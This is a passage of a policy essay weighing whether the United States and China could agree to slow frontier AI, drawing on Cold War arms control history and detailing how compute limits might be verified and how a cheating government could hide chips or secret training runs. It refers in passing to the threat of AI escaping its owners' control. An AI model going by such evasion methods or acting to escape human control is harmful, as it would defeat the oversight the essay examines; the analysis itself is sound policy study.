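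Both governments knew that the bomb was terrible, and each decided that it needed its own. In terms of the trust threshold, the bomb made it much worse to be the side that kept its word while the other cheated, but did little to make cheating dangerous for the cheater. Nuclear weapons seldom threaten the country that owns them, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to threaten its owner. The failure to reach an agreement in 1946 is therefore strong evidence against the general claim that high stakes produce agreement, but weaker evidence against the argument that the risk of losing control of AI could produce one.

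AI today resembles the atomic bomb in 1946 because many people in the leading country expect to stay ahead, and the trailing country suspects that any limit would make its disadvantage permanent. But the United States had a monopoly on the bomb then, while Chinese AI models are now only some months behind American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe think that equal strength would have made a balanced bargain easier to find in 1946, so the present gap is a better starting point. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead would bring the situation closer to 1946, when an overwhelming American lead made the Soviet Union hurry to catch up and gave the United States little reason to compromise.

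In other ways, an agreement on AI is harder to reach than one on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies do most AI development, and that the risk of accidents is harder to see and easier to dismiss as fantasy. The US and Soviet governments failed to agree in 1946 even though photographs of Hiroshima had been widely seen.

### From Cuba to the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Some of the messages between the two leaders took many hours to transmit and translate.

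The Hotline Agreement of 20 June 1963 was the most direct result of the crisis. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward in arms control". Even this idea was older than the crisis, because both governments had included fast communications between leaders in the draft disarmament treaties they submitted in early 1962, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force*. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the line to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding the movements of American ships, according to the notes to the agreement in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). The Chinese defence ministry seemed to treat answering as a favour in 2023, which the Soviet government never did.

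The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* shows that American and British officials had drafted it in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. In the final talks, the Soviets objected to only two clauses in the draft. The Americans dropped the clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviets accepted the one setting out how a country could withdraw.

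The Cuban missile crisis made both leaders keener to agree. As it ended, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy replied that "as we step back from danger, we can together make real progress". But the test-ban talks soon stalled again. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had proposed about that number. Dean, who had spoken informally and without an interpreter, insisted that he had said eight to ten. The two sides were still arguing about what he had said in March. Until late spring, more than six months after the crisis, Khrushchev refused a ban that left out underground tests.

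Burr and Montford credit secret letters between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and then a speech in June in which Kennedy called for easing tensions, with breaking the deadlock. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. The two sides could then agree quickly because they stopped trying to ban underground tests. According to an official history of the American arms control agency, held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), American experts thought they could not tell many underground explosions from earthquakes without visiting the site, but the Soviet government saw such visits as spying. Each country could detect tests in the air, in space or underwater from outside the other's borders, so a ban on those needed no inspectors.

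Khrushchev had a practical reason to object to inspectors. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", and according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union had greatly exaggerated how many weapons it could deliver. Fear of war did not change his position, and when the final talks opened in July 1963, he withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections.

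The treaty also did little to constrain the two arsenals. American military chiefs accepted it on condition that underground testing continued, and the Pentagon began preparing more powerful underground tests the month it was signed. Downs and colleagues would call this a shallow agreement, although it did end most of the fallout. Some underground tests later leaked radioactive gas across borders, which could have counted as a violation. The National Security Archive (2013) found that the two governments avoided criticising each other publicly over these leaks. An agreement on AI might need similar tolerance, because even a government that means to comply will have accidents.

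Fear of war with each other helped bring the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, but so did a shared wish to keep a weaker China from catching up. Kennedy wanted to stop China from getting the bomb, and had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev did not respond, but Harriman thought he wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Chinese leaders understood this motive, which Americans tend to forget when they recommend the treaty to China.

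### Limits on the weapons themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union did not limit the size of their nuclear forces until May 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban crisis. In 1962 the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. After the crisis the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union spent much of the next ten years building missiles. By 1972 it had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States, while the Americans had more bombers and more warheads on each missile.

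SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on both sides. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's missile defences to two sites, later reduced to one. If neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither needed to keep adding missiles to get past the other's defences. A congressional study of the Baruch Plan, published later in 1972 and now on GovInfo, welcomed the agreements for setting limits "at least for a time".

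Neither agreement required inspectors, because by then both countries had satellites that could photograph missile silos and submarine yards. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. Satellites could count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators left warheads out of the agreements, and both sides added thousands more.

Rough equality seems to have mattered more than fear in 1972, since the superpowers had been just as able to imagine a nuclear war in 1963. This supports Plan A's idea that China would find an enforced tie attractive. But the Soviet Union had reached equality by building up its own arsenal, and the United States negotiated in response to that build-up rather than granting equality to get a treaty.

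The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three inspection visits a year, but under the INF Treaty inspectors from each side watched the destruction and lived beside a missile plant in the other's country.

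Fear of war had some part in this. The early 1980s were tense, and in Geneva in 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to prepare the later treaties. But fear did not settle their differences, and their summit in Reykjavik a year later broke down over American missile defences. Gorbachev was probably the bigger change. He wanted to spend less on weapons and was opening up Soviet society, so inspectors threatened his plans much less than they had threatened Khrushchev's bluff.

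### The biological weapons treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It banned an entire class of weapons but did not require routine inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its secret programme, employing tens of thousands of people to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected to the United States, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

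In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and carried on with its biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Sverdlovsk counts against the argument about loss of control, because a weapon killed citizens of the country making it and that country's leaders did not reconsider. The outbreak was small and the government could hide it, so a disaster that threatened the state itself might have had a different effect. But the first serious AI disaster may well look to the government responsible like a small accident that officials can cover up.

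### How the agreements ended

The treaties limiting nuclear forces have since ended. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. New START, signed in 2010, was the last to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. He said that he could not allow American inspectors into nuclear sites while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

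New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Trump did not take it up. Thomas DiNanno, the US official in charge of arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). He wanted any new agreement to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. On 6 February, the Kremlin said both sides saw the need to start talks soon. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was still no dialogue.

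Trump, Xi and Putin returned nuclear weapons to the agenda when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's words about nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the result "useful but woefully insufficient". He pointed out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in 2022 and held a regular nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

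The war in Ukraine raised the danger of a direct clash between the two largest nuclear powers, yet it helped end inspections under New START. The war was still going on in 2023, and Putin could use the treaty to punish the United States for its part in it. In 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had already passed, and both leaders were looking for a way to ease tensions.

### China's own nuclear crises

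Chinese leaders have more experience of nuclear danger than McGuire allows. The United States threatened them with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and Burr and Montford note that China decided to push ahead with a bomb soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan.

In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, but the operator in Beijing refused to put him through. That summer Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and one asked an American diplomat how the United States would react. Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport in September, and they agreed to restart border talks. Chinese leaders still feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, so in October most of them left the capital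 and the armed forces went on alert.

This terrified the Chinese leadership, but it did not lead to a hotline or a test ban. China dug air-raid shelters, kept building its nuclear force and sought better relations with the United States, which President Richard Nixon's visit to Beijing confirmed in 1972. In 1997, years after its quarrel with Moscow had ended, China signed a treaty with Russia and three Central Asian countries that limited troops and weapons near their borders and allowed inspections.

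McGuire could reply that China in 1969 was far weaker than the Soviet Union and had little ability to strike back, so its leaders learned that weakness was dangerous. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev each feared what both of them might do. If that mutual fear is the experience China lacks, its leaders would probably draw the lesson of 1969 again from a crisis in which they felt overmatched by American AI, which is another reason to doubt that maximum pressure would make China want limits.

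China and the United States had a crisis of their own in 1995 and 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the United States sent two aircraft carriers to the area. By 1998 the two governments had agreed to the hotline and the accident accord. These were modest steps, much like those of 1963, and they did little good near Hainan in 2001. China also responded to the carriers by building missiles that could sink them.

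Current American leaders have little of the experience McGuire describes either. Trump was sixteen during the Cuban crisis, and Xi was fifteen when the fighting began at Zhenbao. Officials may have learned from the 1962 crisis, but their successors have still let the treaties lapse.

### Waiting for a crisis

A crisis is not necessary for an agreement. The superpowers agreed on Antarctica and paused their nuclear tests before the Cuban missile crisis, and nuclear parity and satellite surveillance explain the 1972 agreements better than any recent scare does. A crisis is not enough, either. The crises over the U-2, Berlin and Ukraine all damaged arms control, and the Cuban crisis was followed by a huge Soviet build-up as well as a test ban. The Cuban crisis seems to have helped because it frightened both leaders equally, ended without a clear public humiliation for either, and came when an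 agreement requiring little sacrifice from either side was already within reach.

Responsibility for an AI crisis might be harder to establish than it was in the Cuban missile crisis, when the missiles were clearly Soviet. If an AI system disabled a power grid, the US and Chinese governments might spend weeks disputing whether it was an accident, an attack or the work of criminals, and each would have a reason to blame the other's technology.

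Historians can also study only nuclear crises that ended without nuclear war. On 27 October 1962 American ships dropped small explosives to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If the captain had fired, nobody would now recommend the crisis as a route to arms control. McGuire himself rejects waiting for an AI equivalent because it would gamble American security on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus".

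Even a crisis that ended well would leave little time to negotiate an agreement on AI. The US and the Soviet Union signed the test ban treaty a little over nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. McGuire estimates that AI models' hacking ability doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold if an AI agreement took as long as the test ban.

The final test-ban talks in Moscow in July 1963 took only ten days because the negotiators arrived with a draft written eleven months earlier. The published drafts of an agreement to slow AI, such as MIRI's treaty, come from private groups, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has published one.

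## Whether verification can replace trust in an AI agreement

Kokotajlo thinks inspections could replace trust in a deal to slow AI, while McGuire thinks nobody could verify a deal made now. Who is right depends on what the agreement limits. Inspectors could already count the chips in a known data centre if a government let them in. Working out what those chips are computing is much harder, and if a government has hidden a project, inspectors may have nothing to inspect.

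### What inspectors could check

Chips are the obvious place to start verifying an AI agreement, because frontier developers need thousands of specialised ones and very few factories make them. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The UN's scientific advisers think outsiders can check, now or soon, how much compute a developer has, where it is, how the developer uses it, where the training data came from and what safety tests found.

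The simplest method in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification techniques needs no new technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. The two governments would first have to agree in some detail on who could go where.

Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares photographs of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and in Memphis, with their owners' announcements, which did not always match the activity on the ground. A photograph shows buildings and cooling equipment but not how many chips are inside, so satellites are more useful for deciding where to send inspectors than for replacing them.

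An agreement could also limit training by the number of calculations it takes. The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Two models available in 2025, China's DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 calculations respectively, so the treaty would forbid training new models on that scale.

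Inspectors who watched a developer test a model before release would also need to know that the developer released the same model. The developer could give them a digital fingerprint of the tested model to compare with the model in use. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists a match between the tested and released models among the claims that new tools might prove. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, so it has an interest in whether verification is seen to work. A matching fingerprint would show that the model was the same, but not that the test was any good.

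### What inspectors would probably miss

MIRI's treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that does roughly 10^15 calculations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 percent of full speed, a reasonable rate for training, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 calculations, the level at which the treaty bans training. But they would pass 10^22, above which a run needs approval, in 18 days. Small clusters are therefore unlikely to break the ban on big runs, but monitoring medium-sized runs would depend on honesty or informers.

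Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they let developers make a more capable model with the same number of calculations. MIRI would restrict research on them by law, but researchers can do that work without a data centre. Alexander warns in *Introducing Plan A* that once someone can train a dangerous model with a university department's equipment, a deal that doesn't rely on trust becomes impossible. In the comments on the plan's launch post, someone from the AI Futures Project raised a related problem with critics who wanted the two governments to share AI research with each other but not with the public. The commenter argued that if researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and either could use it in secret.

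Inspectors at a developer's data centre also won't see what other people do with a released model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable chips can run it elsewhere.

Rules for military devices are even harder to verify, because no military wants foreigners examining the software in its drones. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that governments could verify rules for large data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But they saw severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons.

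### Plan A's monitoring system

Plan A concentrates on data centres and would bring nearly all the world's AI chips under joint observation in four steps:

1. Each government declares its existing chips and their locations. The other checks the list against the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and looks for sites that use as much electricity as a city.
2. The two governments take joint control of new supply. Chip factories may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries watch where the chips go.
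3. Owners move their chips into licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites".
4. Auditors from each country visit the other's whitesites, where they check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has interfered with it.

80,000 Hours reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Alexander says the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. A reader responding to the project quoted an estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of world compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range is an 80 percent interval and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The team says its members had different intuitions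 about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain.

Monitoring would be cheap if the project's estimates are right. It expects the first round of equipment to cost less than $10 billion and to add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine in 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware. At that rate, monitoring it would cost between $200 million and $2 billion. Companies would probably care more about chips sitting idle during inspections and about what the inspectors learned.

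### Telling training from ordinary use

A whitesite would keep serving customers, so auditors would need to know whether its chips were running finished models (inference) or training new ones. Traffic between the chips gives some indication, because chips training a model together must keep exchanging large updates, while chips serving customers mostly receive questions and send back text.

Plan A would remove the fast links between racks of chips and cap the speed of the rest. At 10 megabytes a second, one uncompressed update for a model with a trillion parameters would take more than a day to send. A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. Researchers have already trained fairly large models this way, although not at frontier scale, so a speed limit would slow secret training but might not stop it.

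*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a way to check the traffic into and out of an AI cluster. Devices on every cable connecting the cluster to the outside would compute a short fingerprint of all the data that passed. The owner would keep the data, but an auditor could later pick a sample and demand the originals. The owner could not substitute an innocent version because its fingerprint wouldn't match. Auditors would then rerun the declared model on the same inputs and check whether it gave the same outputs.

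Inspectors could catch a persistent cheat by checking very little of the traffic. If they check one record in a thousand at random, someone who falsifies n records escapes with probability 0.999^n, which is 37 percent for 1,000 false records and 0.7 percent for 5,000. Training a large model secretly would normally require falsifying far more records than that. This assumes that every cable has a working device, and the method can't find chips that nobody has declared.

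A data centre could also keep the results of secret training in its memory and use them later. Auditors would prevent this by wiping the memory from time to time and making the owner prove that nothing survived. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from early experiments that this would take about 24 hours for a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer systems, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks it would take about 43 minutes. Disks could be kept out of the monitored racks, but auditors would then have to watch the connection between the racks and the disks.

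### The tools that do not exist yet

In July 2026 Alexander said that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Amodo has been less encouraging about progress so far. It divided the work on its method, which combines network devices with repeated computation, into 17 engineering tasks. According to *Fides*, an independent software project that tries to fill some of the gaps, Amodo rated only four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. Friedman notes that the unfinished work includes physical inspection and protection against hidden signals leaking from the equipment.

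The trials are also tiny. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of H200s, while the largest AI supercomputers already had more than 100,000 chips in early 2025. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has installed its tools in racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to defeat them. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The company says in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* that it wants to learn which combinations of tools survive an attack, and at what cost. That is the right question, because a device that works only when its owner cooperates is no use to a suspicious government.

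McGuire is therefore right about Plan A, because if the two governments signed it today, neither could check that the other was complying. But he is wrong about agreements in general, since inspectors could use existing methods to verify a limit on the number of chips in declared data centres. The rest of the verification depends on work that has barely begun, and Kokotajlo's own timeline leaves only about two years to finish it.

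The two governments could test verification equipment before agreeing to any limits. Amodo cites a 1988 exercise as a model, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. A similar trial could use one civilian data centre in each country, with no frontier models or military work in either.

### What an undeclared 1 percent could do

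Hiding even 1 percent of compute can be dangerous because the total is so large. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the deal begins. That figure is a forecast, and the result below scales in proportion to it. The calculation also assumes that the hidden chips spend the whole year on one training run, at 40 percent of full speed.

| Step | Amount |
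|---|---|
| World AI compute, start of 2029 | 200 million H100-equivalents |
| Undeclared 1 percent | 2 million H100-equivalents |
| Calculations per second at 40 percent of full speed | 8 × 10^20 |
| Calculations in a year | about 2.5 × 10^28 |

That is about 5,000 times the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B and 25,000 times the limit in MIRI's treaty. Developers of the best models seldom publish their training compute, so the baseline here is a run of 3.2 × 10^26 calculations, which is 100,000 H100s running for three months, or roughly what the largest machines of early 2025 could manage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold each year. If frontier runs have kept pace, one in December 2026 takes about ten times the baseline, and the hidden chips could complete seven or eight such runs in a year. At the same growth rate, a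 frontier run at the start of 2029 would take about 200 times the baseline, and the hidden chips could complete only two-fifths of one in a year.

A cheat with 1 percent could therefore build something well beyond today's models but would lag behind an open race, and it is debatable whether the lag would be long enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that a developer with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) to go through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. At the growth rate above, a leading company in 2029 would be training on about 20 million H100-equivalents, ten times as many as the hidden project. If that company could get through the explosion in a year, the hidden project would need about six years.

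Alexander says the project's own calculation gives a cheat "somewhere north of a decade". The difference comes largely from the number of chips. In the scenario branch where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, for which the same rule gives nearly 18 years. The estimate also depends on how much the cheat learns from everyone else. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which a secret project could read. To limit this, the plan holds back new algorithms and lets progress come mostly from more chips, which the secret project can't get.

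Two million chips would also be hard to hide in one place. If they were actual H100s, they would draw 1.4 gigawatts before counting cooling, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Newer chips would need less power for the same work. A government could divide them among 100 sites of 20,000, each much like an ordinary data centre, but it would then have to train over slower links and rely on many more people to keep the secret. Verification lowers the trust threshold if it would reveal such a project early enough for the other side to respond, even if it couldn't prevent one.

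### Chips that Beijing cannot find

Plan A's declaration assumes that each government knows what chips it has. Smuggling makes that doubtful for China, as Kokotajlo points out. Companies that bought banned chips had strong reason to hide them from American investigators, and false names on invoices mislead Chinese officials too.

Suppose American intelligence believes smugglers have brought 300,000 chips into China, and the Chinese government, after an honest search, declares 200,000. The missing 100,000 might be in a secret laboratory or in the storerooms of companies afraid to declare them, or the American estimate might be wrong. Inspectors could visit every declared site without finding out which explanation is right. Yet 100,000 chips would have made one of the largest AI supercomputers in the world in early 2025, so the American government could hardly ignore the discrepancy.

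An amnesty might help. Companies could declare smuggled chips by a deadline and keep them in monitored data centres, with no penalty for themselves or their suppliers. That would reward people who broke American law, and Congress would probably object, but punishing them would make the declaration less complete. The Chinese government would also have to trust that the United States was not collecting names for its next round of sanctions.

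China's own chips create the reverse problem. Nvidia's records can help American officials estimate how many of its chips reached China, but they don't cover the output of Chinese factories. China would have to disclose those factories' records, including production rates and failures, which it has good reason to keep from a government that is trying to hold back its chip industry.

New chips could report their own location, but Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such chips still need better protection against tampering. The feature also would not help find chips already in use. Closing the smuggling routes now would at least stop the number of untraced chips from growing. This is the part of McGuire's maximum pressure that would make a later agreement easier to check, whatever its effect on China's willingness to sign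 one.

### Secrets and targets

Better equipment would not by itself make inspections acceptable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman ask why rivals seldom agree to stop arming when both would save money. They argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but the same information may help its rival attack or overtake it. Sometimes any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy one side would reveal more than the other can tolerate, so they reach no deal, even if both would have kept it. Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in the disarmament of Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War.

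Inspecting data centres carries less risk of exposing targets than inspecting nuclear weapons does, because satellites can already find a data centre the size of a small town. Inspections would reveal more to an attacker if they showed which buildings did military work or where the power supply was weakest.

Protecting secrets is the greater difficulty. Suppose engineers shielded the auditors' equipment so well that it could leak only 1,000 bits a second. At that rate, a thief would need about 250 years to copy a model with a trillion parameters, but only 24 seconds to copy a one-page description of a new training method, about 3,000 characters long. A good training method may be worth more to a rival than last year's model.

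Plan A avoids part of this conflict by making companies publish research they would otherwise keep secret, but this requirement doesn't cover military uses. Amodo prefers to let outsiders check a few narrow claims while the owner withholds its weights, training data and customer records. Such a system would be easier to accept but harder to build.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why some technologies make the conflict worse. They compare technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and when the technology is widespread, a close look exposes many things unrelated to the agreement. Arms control is hardest when both are true.

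Limits on AI in general are hard to verify because the same chip can help a bank detect fraud or an army plan an air strike, and because banks, hospitals, shops and armies all use AI. Limits on missiles were easier to verify. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors outside a Russian factory x-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. Inspectors looking for a secret training run would have no such minimum size to go by.

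Frontier training is easier to verify, at least for now, because it takes place in a small number of very large data centres. Plan A and MIRI's treaty limit all large training runs, whatever their purpose, so inspectors have to tell training from inference but not military models from commercial ones. The drawback is that both countries give up civilian as well as military progress. An agreement that banned only military AI would do less economic harm but would be almost impossible to verify.

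### Deciding what the evidence means

Friedman objects that such a system would still depend on trust. The two governments would have to rely on the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring devices, the inspectors, the rules for classifying findings and the body that settled disputes. Each would also have to believe that the other wasn't using inspections to spy.

Some of these demands are easier to meet than others. Each country could send its own inspectors, and MIRI's treaty supports separate verification by the United States and China so that neither has to accept the other's word. Cankaya and colleagues designed their fingerprinting method to work without a processor that both sides trust. But a country's own inspectors can't tell it what the other country left out of its first declaration, and no device can determine whether an odd reading is a violation.

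False alarms would be common. If 1,000 sites each ran one check a day, and one check in a thousand failed by accident, auditors would face about one false alarm a day. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if a government treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating. It recommends that the two sides test the system first to learn what usually goes wrong. They would also agree on a procedure for suspicious readings, in which the accused country would reveal more at each stage until both sides could tell whether the cause was error or malice.

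Under MIRI's treaty, the final decision would rest with an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. In a dispute between the two, the council would probably split, and each government would rely on its own judgement. The accused country would also face the most intrusive questions just when it trusted the other least, so it might refuse to answer them even if it had made an honest mistake.

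## Whether Washington and Beijing see the same dangers

A government will accept intrusive inspections only if it fears something worse. In 2026 senior officials in both countries spoke more dramatically about AI than before, but they feared different dangers. American leaders worried mostly about China winning the race and about hackers with powerful models. Chinese leaders called for human control of AI and also worried about threats to Communist Party rule. The argument that high stakes can overcome distrust depends mainly on each government fearing that its own AI might act against it, a danger neither leadership has clearly accepted.

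### Washington after Mythos

The second Trump administration at first treated AI safety as an obstacle. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that had asked developers to test their models for safety. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that countries would win the future "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recalls.

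After Anthropic said in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest banks. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that financial institutions had warned that advanced models could expose the systems they use to pay each other. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives could not handle all its traffic. Bessent therefore came to AI policy worried that somebody might use a model to break into the banks, which is a very different danger from AI escaping human control.

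By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. That is probably mostly right, but a source told Axios that officials had been working on a testing framework before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) cites the approaching midterm elections as another cause.

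The new caution had limits. On 21 May Trump called off an order on AI a few hours before he was due to sign it, telling reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS (2026). The order he issued on 2 June invites companies to show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before they give it to other partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Participation was voluntary in both versions. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that Mythos changed the administration's approach very little.

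That goes a little too far. Mueller reported that, later in June, Anthropic was negotiating to bring Mythos and its consumer version, Fable, back online after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. The administration took the danger of hacking seriously enough to disrupt its own country's leading developer. But it dealt with that danger by using its power over an American company, which required nothing from China.

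### One belief, two policies

"If we don't win in AI," Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April, "then it's game over." He expected the technology to define daily life within "a year, maybe 18 months", according to *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026). The same month, he put the American lead at three to six months, as The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) reported. If both estimates are right, a six-month American pause would use up the entire lead at a critical time.

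In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" of AI, greater than safety or lost jobs (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September, days before he met He Lifeng for the first AI dialogue, he was saying that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (Bloomberg, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

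Another of Bessent's remarks is more promising for diplomacy. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. If that is his real objection, a Chinese pause that American inspectors could check would answer it. But he has also said that the biggest risk is China getting ahead. If he believes that, he has reason to prefer a lead to equal restraint. He hasn't had to choose between these positions because China has not offered a verified pause.

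Trump faced the question more directly in September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins" and that unnamed "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he telephoned a conference in Los Angeles and called the warnings a hoax. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes him as saying "The robots are not going to be taking over the world" (The Straits Times).

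Amodei and Trump agree that AI will largely decide which countries are powerful, but they disagree about whether the winner could control what it had built. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall separates the two questions by describing one race with China for economic and military supremacy and another towards superintelligence itself, which he calls alien to American strategic thinking. Only officials who fear the technology itself, as well as losing the race, have a reason to slow down.

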